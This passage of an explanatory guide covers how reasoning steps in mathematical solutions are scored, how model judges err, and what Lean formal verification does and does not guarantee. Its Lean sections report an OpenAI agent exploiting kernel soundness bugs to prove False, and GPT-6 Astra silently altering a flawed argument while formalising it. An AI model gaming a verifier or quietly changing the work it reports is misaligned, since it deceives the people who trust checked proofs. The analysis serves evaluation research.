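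The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, if the errors are independent, but it penalises length. A solution with thirty sound steps, each scored 0.98, gets 0.55, while a three-step solution with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 gets 0.59. Using the minimum step score avoids this but treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with ten.

Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum of a solution's step scores, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative. When they used each version to select one of 1,860 solutions for each problem, the share of right answers ranged only from 77.4% to 78.2%. But they checked only the final answers, so the experiment can't show which rule is best at rejecting unsound solutions with right answers.

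The Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS) gives extra weight to early errors. It is the step score that Zheng and colleagues used in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, whose set of problems is called ReasoningMath-Plus. Each step gets a value vᵢ of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. For a solution with N steps,

HCRS = max(0, (10/N) · Σ vᵢ − P_length − P_first)

P_length is the deduction for length mentioned earlier, with L steps in the reference solution:

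P_length = min(3, 4η · r · eʳ), where r = |N − L|/L

The factor η is 1.5 if the solution is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. If the first error is at step t, the other deduction is

P_first = 5 · (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max)

H(t) is the cumulative hazard. At each step, traces that were still correct go wrong at some rate, and H(t) is the sum of these rates up to step t. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from the traces of 14 models. A solution loses the full 5 points for an error at step 1, fewer for a later error, and none for an error after step 25.

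Suppose the reference solution to the rectangle problem has five steps. Then r = 0.2 and P_length is 0.98. If H(2) is a tenth of H_max, P_first is 4.5. The result depends on how the judge treats the carried-forward errors:

| Steps marked invalid | Mean × 10 | HCRS | Combined with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 8.33 | 2.86 | 5.0 |
| 3, 4 and 6 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 to 6 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.0 |

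The last column is 0.7 times the HCRS plus 3 points for the right answer.

Early errors can do more damage because more steps may depend on them. But a step's position is only a rough substitute for the dependency list. If step 3 had been a side remark that no later step used, HCRS would still have deducted 4.5 points. A false final step also invalidates a proof, as a false first step does.

Zheng and colleagues chose the constants to match human scores, but their human graders used a similar rule. The graders gave up to 7 points for covering the reference steps and 3 for the answer, then deducted up to 1 point each for redundancy, an early first error and a lack of rigour. The rectangle solution covers two of the five reference steps, so it would get 2.8 + 3 − 0.6 = 5.2, minus up to 1 point for rigour. Because the graders deducted points for early errors, matching their scores is weak evidence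 that early errors deserve extra weight.

### Valid solutions that differ from the reference

The rectangle problem also has a geometric solution. Draw a square with side a + b = 14 and put a right-angled triangle with legs a and b in each corner, so that the four hypotenuses form a smaller, tilted square. Its side is the rectangle's diagonal, 10. The large square has area 196, the small one has area 100, and the four triangles have a total area of 2ab. So 2ab = 96 and the area of the rectangle is 48.

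This proof is complete, but it never states that a² + b² = 100 or expands (a + b)². A marker who applied the scheme above literally would give it 3 points, for a + b = 14 and the area, but would give 4 points to the unsound six-step solution.

Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the marking scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, and to give credit for other valid methods. They also compared flexible and strict instructions for automatic graders. With strict instructions, the most accurate grader, based on OpenAI's o3, gave 0.3 points less than the experts on average. With flexible instructions, its average scores almost matched theirs. Two weaker models were more accurate with strict instructions, because flexible ones led them to give too many points.

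Reference steps can also lead a judge to reject valid solutions that take a different route. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a model judge that saw only the correct answer agreed with human graders better than HCRS did, whose judge also saw the reference steps (0.61 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zheng and colleagues suspect that the first judge was more willing to accept other valid routes.

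A grader can avoid most of this unfairness by checking the argument before looking at the scheme. If every step the conclusion depends on is sound, the solution deserves full marks whatever method it uses. Partial credit is harder to assign. If the geometric solution had stopped after drawing the two squares, no line of the scheme would cover that progress, and the grader would have to write new checkpoints for the geometric method and apply them to every other solution that uses it.

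## Using models as judges and measuring their mistakes

Careful grading takes people a long time. Labeling the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions of *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per solution. Anyone with thousands of solutions to grade will probably want a model to do it, and will need to know how often that model is wrong.

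### How automatic judges work

To build a process reward model, developers take a language model and add a scoring head, a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of a next token. The model represents the text up to each token as a vector of numbers. If h is the vector at the end of a step, the head typically calculates

score = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets w and b. The score lies between 0 and 1, and developers read it as the probability that the step is good. The model needs only one pass through the solution, so it is fast, but it gives no reasons. If it scores step 3 of the rectangle solution at 0.30, the user has no explanation to check.

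A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to grade. It writes a critique and then gives either a verdict on each step, the position of the first error, or a score out of 7. For step 3, it might write that a rectangle with a whole-number perimeter can have sides that are not whole numbers. A person can easily confirm this. However, a model's written critique may not be the real basis for its verdict.

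A panel combines several judges, or several runs of one judge, by a rule such as a majority vote. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of errors. A majority vote misses 10.4% if they miss errors independently, but still 20% if they all miss the same ones.

### Labels from people and labels from continuations

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, so the meaning of its scores depends on where the labels came from. OpenAI paid people to read and label the steps in PRM800K. It is cheaper to cut a solution off after a step, have a model continue it many times, and count how often it reaches the known answer:

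label = (continuations that reach the right answer)/(all continuations)

Suppose a small model continues the rectangle solution sixteen times from each of three points:

| Text so far | Continuations that reach 48 | Is the last step sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 12 of 16 | yes |
| Steps 1 and 2, then "so 2a² − 28a + 96 = 0" | 10 of 16 | yes |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 16 of 16 | no |

These counts are invented, but the pattern is plausible. After step 3, the model only has to find two whole numbers whose squares add up to 100, which is easy. After the quadratic equation, it can still make a mistake in the algebra. The false step therefore gets the best label of the three.

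These labels measure how useful a step is to one model on one problem, much like the utility score described earlier. More continuations would make them more precise, but they still wouldn't measure whether the step is sound. Pandit and colleagues raise this objection to process reward models in general, saying they measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. The objection applies most directly to models trained on continuations. Labeling by continuations also requires an answer to compare with, so it can't label the steps of a proof.

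### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench became a standard test of judges after its release in 2024. Its score combines E, the share of flawed solutions where the judge finds the first error, with C, the share of clean solutions that the judge clears:

score = 2·E·C/(E + C)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. A judge that marked every solution correct would have C = 100% and E = 0%, so it would score 0.

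Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. ProcessBench mostly contains problems with short answers, solved by models that are now old. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Of these solutions, 78.5% were to open-ended problems, where a judge can't rely on having seen the answer.

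Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, graded every step with the official solution at hand, and reviewers checked their work three times. The annotators marked carried-forward errors as wrong, so steps 4 and 6 of the rectangle solution would fail along with step 3. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

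The table shows six of the 29 judges. Both columns use the harmonic mean, but the first combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of correct steps accepted.

| Judge | Verdict on every step | Position of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
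| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Tossing a coin for every step would score 50 in the first column. The weaker prompted judges score lower because they accept nearly every step. The published averages imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% and caught 44%. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 probably do better. But a developer who uses a small open model to save money may still get a judge that accepts most wrong steps.

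Longer reasoning helped more than repeated voting. The first-column score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to sixteen quick gradings was hardly better than a single grading. Asking for a verdict on every step, and taking the first "wrong" as the answer, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating the first error from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, from 45.2 to 33.6.

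Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps, and took this as some reason for optimism about judges. But a model can achieve this with very little skill at judging. If 60% of its steps are correct and it approves all of them, 60% of its verdicts are right. To do better, it only has to reject a few more wrong steps than correct ones.

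### Inserted errors and deleted steps

A tester can also damage a good solution on purpose, so that the error is known in advance. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. The title refers to faithfulness, but the test measures what this reference calls soundness and completeness.

For the soundness test, a language model rewrote one step near the middle of a reasoning trace so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three judges first saw the trace only up to and including that step, then saw the whole trace. The researchers repeated both tests with the original step to count false alarms.

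| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered step flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Original step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Altered trace flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Correct position given | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Original trace flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also flagged nearly three times as many original steps as o4-mini did. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. False alarms are more likely on whole traces because each step is another chance for one. If a judge had an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, it would flag 41% of sound traces with 13 steps, the median length here. Some of the flagged original steps may have contained real errors that the human labellers overlooked.

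For the completeness test, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the three judges for a score from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. The correlation with the reference scores was at most 0.33. This evidence is limited because GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores, with the deleted steps in view, and no person checked them. Some of the deleted steps may also have been routine enough for a reader to restore. But all three judges scored too high at every level of deletion, so a high completeness score from a similar judge is poor evidence that a proof has no gaps.

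### Agreement with human markers

When a judge gives a score out of 7, a near miss should count for more than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by penalising the square of the difference between two markers' scores. For scores i and j on an eight-point scale,

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ·Oᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼ·Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions that the first marker scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each marker's scores were shuffled at random among the solutions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffled scores would give.

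Suppose a person and two judges mark four solutions:

| Marker | Scores |
|---|---|
| Person | 0, 1, 6, 7 |
| Judge A | 1, 1, 6, 4 |
| Judge B | 6, 7, 6, 7 |

Judge A's squared differences from the person are 1, 0, 0 and 9, with a mean of 2.5. Pairing every human score with every score from Judge A gives a mean squared difference of 14, so κ = 1 − 2.5/14 = 0.82. Judge B matches the person's score exactly on two solutions but passes the two bad ones, and its κ is only 0.03. A judge that gave every solution the same score would have a κ of 0.

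Ospanov and colleagues used this statistic in October 2026 to test 20 models on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. They had planted errors, most often logical gaps and misapplied theorems, in correct proofs to match a target score. Two human annotators' scores agreed at 0.76 and were within one point of each other for 85% of the solutions. No model matched this agreement, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 0.69 when the researchers averaged sixteen gradings and supplied a reference solution and a marking scheme.

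With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance. But most of the other models were much further behind, and most gave scores that were too high. GPT-5's were about 1 point too high on average, and GPT-4o's about 3. The test did not include GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the best current judges match people. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones models make by themselves.

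A more elaborate procedure helped some of the models. For each score from 0 to 7, the model wrote an argument that the solution deserved that score. The same model then rated how fair the arguments were, and the software focused on scores whose arguments had been rated highly or had few ratings so far. Compared with a majority vote of sixteen ordinary gradings, this procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely improved.

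### Cheap judges, leading judges and panels

Many users only need to know whether a solution passes. In August 2026, Grayzel compared judges on this question in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. He used olympiad solutions that experts had scored from 0 to 7 for Luong and colleagues, and counted 6 or more as a pass. Each judge saw a reference solution but no marking scheme. The table covers a sample of 200.

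| Judge | Same verdict as the experts | Cohen's kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every solution | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The last row shows why the percentages alone are misleading. Most of the solutions were bad, so a program that failed all of them would agree with the experts 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

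κ = (p − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Grayzel also ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions as a panel, which passed a solution only if all three judges did. The panel passed 31.0% of the solutions and the experts passed 34.1%, so pₑ = 0.310 × 0.341 + 0.690 × 0.659 = 0.560. The panel and the experts agreed on 87.9% of the solutions, which gives κ = (0.879 − 0.560)/(1 − 0.560) = 0.725.

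The two best cheap judges were therefore about as good as the expensive ones at deciding whether a solution passes, at between 1% and 10% of the cost. The sample is too small to rank the cheap judges. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.5% in the best of its four runs but averaged 85.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on the full set of 1,000 solutions. Gemma-4-31B went from the worst of the cheap judges to the best on a second set of 435 graded proofs.

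The effect of the panel's rule was more stable. Grayzel's figures imply these rates for the 1,000 solutions:

| Rule for passing | Bad solutions caught | Good solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two judges pass it | 84% | 91% |
| All three judges pass it | 93% | 78% |

Requiring all three is the better rule if wrongly accepting a proof does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, but the experts had failed about one in seven of the solutions that passed under it. Many of these 45 solutions were borderline. The experts gave 32 of them a 4 or 5, while Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. He also had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed solutions without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with the experts on 22 of them, so the disagreements were not mostly obvious mistakes by the judges.

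For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues used a stricter panel of three judges, all leading models that could use code to check calculations. If the judges' scores for a proof were close, the panel's score was the lowest of the three. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and scored the proof again, and the panel's score was the lowest of the new scores. The table shows how many percentage points the panel's and each judge's scores were above or below the final scores after human review.

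| Judge | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | +11.3 | +19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.0 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The panel's scores were very close to the human scores, but so were GPT-5.4's alone, so the other two judges added little here. Taking the lowest score also works only if the judges' errors are mostly from scoring too high. The human reviewers had read the judges' explanations, which probably made the agreement look somewhat better than if they had marked independently.

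### What reference solutions and marking schemes change

Without a reference solution, a judge has to work out how the problem should be solved before it can tell whether a step is missing. Ospanov and colleagues graded the same 48 solutions both ways. These are the kappas for an average of sixteen gradings:

| Judge | With reference and scheme | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
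| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The extra material helped the stronger judges a great deal but made the two small ones worse. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a small model treats each line of the scheme as a reason to award the points. Qwen3-8B gave 2.9 points too many with the scheme and 1.0 too many without it. GPT-5 gave about 1 point too many with the scheme and 0.6 too few without it, so the same judge can err in either direction.

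A scheme also has to be well written. Dekoninck and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft one for each USAMO problem from several reference solutions, then had to revise most of the drafts substantially. Some did not allow for small variations on a valid method. Even after revision, small phrasing problems often misled the judges and became a major source of disagreement with the human reviewers. The researchers write that they had underestimated how much the schemes mattered. A developer who changes a scheme's wording should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates.

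Research problems usually come without a marking scheme or a known solution. Results like Grayzel's may not apply to them, because his judges could compare each proof with a correct one. He cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy.

### What sways a judge

People often worry that a judge misses more bad steps when the final answer is right. None of the tests above isolates this effect, but it would be easy to measure. A tester could submit the rectangle solution with the correct reference answer, 48, and again with a false one, 44. Step 3 is equally wrong both times, so if the judge flags it more often with the false reference, the answer is influencing its verdict.

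There is better evidence that plausible wording makes a judge miss errors. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini caught over 93% of the errors that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those in moderately reworded steps. There were only 37 moderately reworded steps, so the difference is uncertain. The steps it missed had fewer mathematical symbols and more phrases like "let" and "substitute", and its critiques of them tended to include the claim that the step "directly follows". To reduce the influence of style, Dekoninck and colleagues had a model rewrite every USAMO proof in a uniform format before grading. A rewrite could accidentally fill a gap in a proof, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand.

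Judges may also favour their own output, but this is hard to separate from general leniency. Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own USAMO proofs 12 percentage points too high, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored those same proofs 19 points too high and its own only 11 points too high. Both judges seem to have been lenient towards weak proofs, whichever model wrote them.

Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to detect. A fair test of whether models are lenient towards their own proofs needs at least two judges and two writers, so that researchers can compare how a model judges its own proofs with how it judges other models' proofs and with how other models judge its proofs.

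Judges overlook missing arguments in natural solutions as well as in ones with deleted steps. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step because two polynomials that are equal at one point need not be identical. Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the judge, accepted it without mentioning the generalisation. Trace B has the same fault, and a judge that misses it will be weakest on some of the most common kinds of solution that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

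### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Suppose a model answers 90% of problems correctly, and the judge flags 20% of those correct answers as having unsound solutions. Let f be that flagged share, c the share of unsound solutions the judge catches, k the share of sound solutions it clears, and u the true unsound share. The flags consist of caught errors and false alarms:

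f = c·u + (1 − k)·(1 − u)

Solving for u gives

u = (f + k − 1)/(c + k − 1)

If the judge catches 80% of unsound solutions and clears 90% of sound ones, then u = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70 = 14.3%. The share of all problems that have both a right answer and a sound solution is then 0.90 × (1 − 0.143) = 77.1%.

In a test of 1,000 problems, 900 answers are right, but about 129 of their solutions are unsound. The judge flags 103 of the unsound solutions and 77 of the 771 sound ones, so more than 40% of its 180 flags are false alarms. A tester who believed every flag would report that 72% of the problems had right answers with sound solutions, instead of 77.1%. The judge's error rates are invented, but they are close to those of Grayzel's majority vote.

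The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The judge's rates are the same for these solutions as for the ones used to measure them. All three leading judges in Hard2Verify caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, so the rates depend on which model wrote the solution. They should also come from solutions with right answers, where the errors may be harder to notice.
- The human labels behind the rates are correct and use the same definition of a gap.
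- The answer checker makes no mistakes.
- c + k is well above 1. At exactly 1 the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

The estimate is especially sensitive to k. If the judge clears 85% of sound solutions instead of 90%, the estimate falls to 7.7%, and if it clears 95%, the estimate rises to 20%. Changing c to 70% or 90% only moves the estimate to 16.7% or 12.5%. The estimate depends more on k because most of the solutions are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them.

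People have to measure c and k by grading some solutions themselves. If they grade S sound and U unsound solutions, and the judge grades n solutions with right answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − u)²·k(1 − k)/S + u²·c(1 − c)/U]/(c + k − 1)²

With n = 900 and an audit of 100 sound and 100 unsound solutions, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points, so the unsound share could be from 6% to 23%. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires auditing about 600 sound and 100 unsound solutions.

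A random sample of 700 solutions with right answers would contain roughly those numbers. But once people have graded that sample, they can count the unsound solutions directly, which gives a margin of 2.6 points without a judge. Grading about 190 would be enough for a margin of 5 points. The correction therefore saves work only when the same audit is used for many later batches, and the assumption that the rates stay the same then becomes more doubtful with every new model.

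For a single batch, it is better to use the judge's verdicts to choose which solutions people grade. Suppose they grade 40 of the 180 flagged solutions and find 23 unsound, then grade 60 of the 720 cleared ones and find 2 unsound. The estimated share of unsound solutions is 0.20 × 23/40 + 0.80 × 2/60 = 14.2%. Its margin of error is also about 5 points, although that figure is rough because so few of the cleared solutions were unsound. This method takes about half as much reading as a purely random sample, and it doesn't depend on error rates measured on other solutions.

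## Checking the argument in a formal proof language

A model judge reads ordinary prose, in which a missing inference can look much like an obvious one. In a formal proof language, a program checks every inference against fixed rules and rejects the proof if one is missing. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a Lean proof of the square rule that Trace B inferred from three sums:

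```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The text from `theorem` to `:=` is the statement that, for every natural number n, adding up 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1 gives n². The rest is the proof. The `zero` line covers the empty sum. The `succ` lines assume the rule for n under the name `ih`, split off the last term and replace the remaining sum with n². That leaves n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which `ring` proves by algebra. Trace B left out this step, and Lean would not accept the theorem without it.

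Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, as *AIProver* (2026) explains. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that the expression has that type. Commands such as `ring` are small programs that search for a proof and write it out as a long expression. If `ring` has a bug, the kernel should reject any invalid proof it produces. An author can put `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will still compile the file with a warning, so anyone checking a file has to look for that word.

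Lean takes as input a statement, a proof, and definitions of every term in them. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. The input does not include the English sentence "the first n odd numbers add up to n²", so Lean cannot check that the formal statement matches it. If someone added the assumption n ≤ 3, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would cover only the cases that Trace B had already checked.

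A claim that "Lean checked the proof" can therefore answer up to three questions:

- Is the formal theorem proved? The kernel settles this.
- Does the formal theorem state the intended one? Someone has to compare the two statements, including the definitions they use.
- Does the formal proof follow the written argument? Someone has to compare the two proofs.

The last question matters most to a person grading a model's steps, and it is the easiest to forget. Lean can prove that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100 by adding them. That proof would certify the answer of Traces A, B, C and D without checking any of their steps.

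Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system had written in 11 days.

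### Four questions about OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026. Its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

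The retractions are weak evidence that the formal proofs made a difference. If three retractions fell at random among the 722 papers, all three would be in papers without Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³). If the three papers shared one sign error, they count as a single event and the chance is 55%. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the papers with Lean code, but that depends on what the code contains.

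Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI system wrote it.

A Lean statement can differ in meaning from the informal statement it is meant to express. The post gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the definition because the statement is well-formed, even though it is false.

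Trying to prove the statement would reveal this mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

A result can come with Lean code even though Lean hasn't checked its main theorem. For about 38 of the results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. These 38 are roughly 13% of the results with code. The share is rough because the post puts the number of results with code at 290, which is 40% of 722, not 45%.

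Comparing statements can be a lot of work. A system from the company Axiom has proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false, but the proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem weaker.

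Checking whether the code compiles depends on having enough computing power. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** Xena Project's last two questions are about cheating, deliberate or not, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how to check a set of Lean files for it. A file can compile and still contain `sorry`, or an extra axiom that assumes what the author was supposed to prove. A tool called Comparator checks for such tricks. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the user supplies a challenge file, a solution file, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms. The tool compares the theorems in the two files, so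 secretly changing one in the solution file doesn't help the author.

**Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?** Before July 2026 this might have sounded paranoid.

### How far to trust the kernel

A checker could accept a false theorem because its rules are inconsistent or, more realistically, because the program has bugs and applies them wrongly. Hales addresses the rules. Lean is based on a form of type theory, which, like set theory, was developed to avoid the paradoxes found in mathematics in the early 1900s. He cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates standard set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. An inconsistency in the rules would therefore probably be a disaster for ordinary mathematics too.

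On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. An ill-formed expression in that part was enough to prove False, from which any statement follows. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

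The "disproof" had also passed Nanoda, a separately written kernel. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both this bug and the gap in Lean's kernel. Comparator gave no protection either, according to the release note from Lean (2026).

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case of one catching a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and he compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but then can't start. Two days later, De Moura, the creator of Lean, reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in the kernel, and that Nanoda caught all of them. This answers most of Paulson's objection, though the researcher found the mistakes by deliberately searching for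 them, not in a proof that anyone had believed.

An accidental mistake in an ordinary proof would not have triggered the Collatz bug, because Lean's usual front end catches the faulty expression. An author has to write code that passes the expression straight to the kernel. But rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its output creates an incentive to find such a route, and models are now good at finding them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later release fixed three more soundness problems, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to produce two separate proofs of False. OpenAI built the Lean code for its October papers on the version after those fixes.

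Since mid-October, Lean has come with a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a consistency proof that Claude wrote under close human supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that this proof assumes set theory is consistent, that the compiler that builds the kernel could still have bugs, and that the separate kernels can't yet handle the very largest projects. Even so, a false theorem would now have to get past several programs, so for most papers with Lean code, a wrong statement is much more likely than a kernel error.

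### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it is not a translation of the written proof and so can't show that the written proof is correct. They do not dispute that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

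The first example is the simple claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a "proof" based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong (at x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) = 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. The user then has a valid Lean proof of the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

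One of their Navier–Stokes examples concerns a periodic function F of two variables. A lemma in the paper inverts a certain derivative N and bounds the size of the result. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. Then the two versions are

written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K don't depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative.

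The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Inverting N can raise the exponent by one, and taking m derivatives raises it by m more, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite, because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and sums terms of about |k|^−4. The written bound looks correct by this count, but it has no formal proof, so a mathematician reusing the lemma couldn't cite the Lean code for it.

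The other example is a more substantial change. To show that two solutions must coincide, the paper bounds a pressure term using only a local measure of how much the two velocities differ. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference. The written proof relies on a published theorem about a family of operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about them and a different inequality. Perhaps this was easier for the model than formalising the published theorem.

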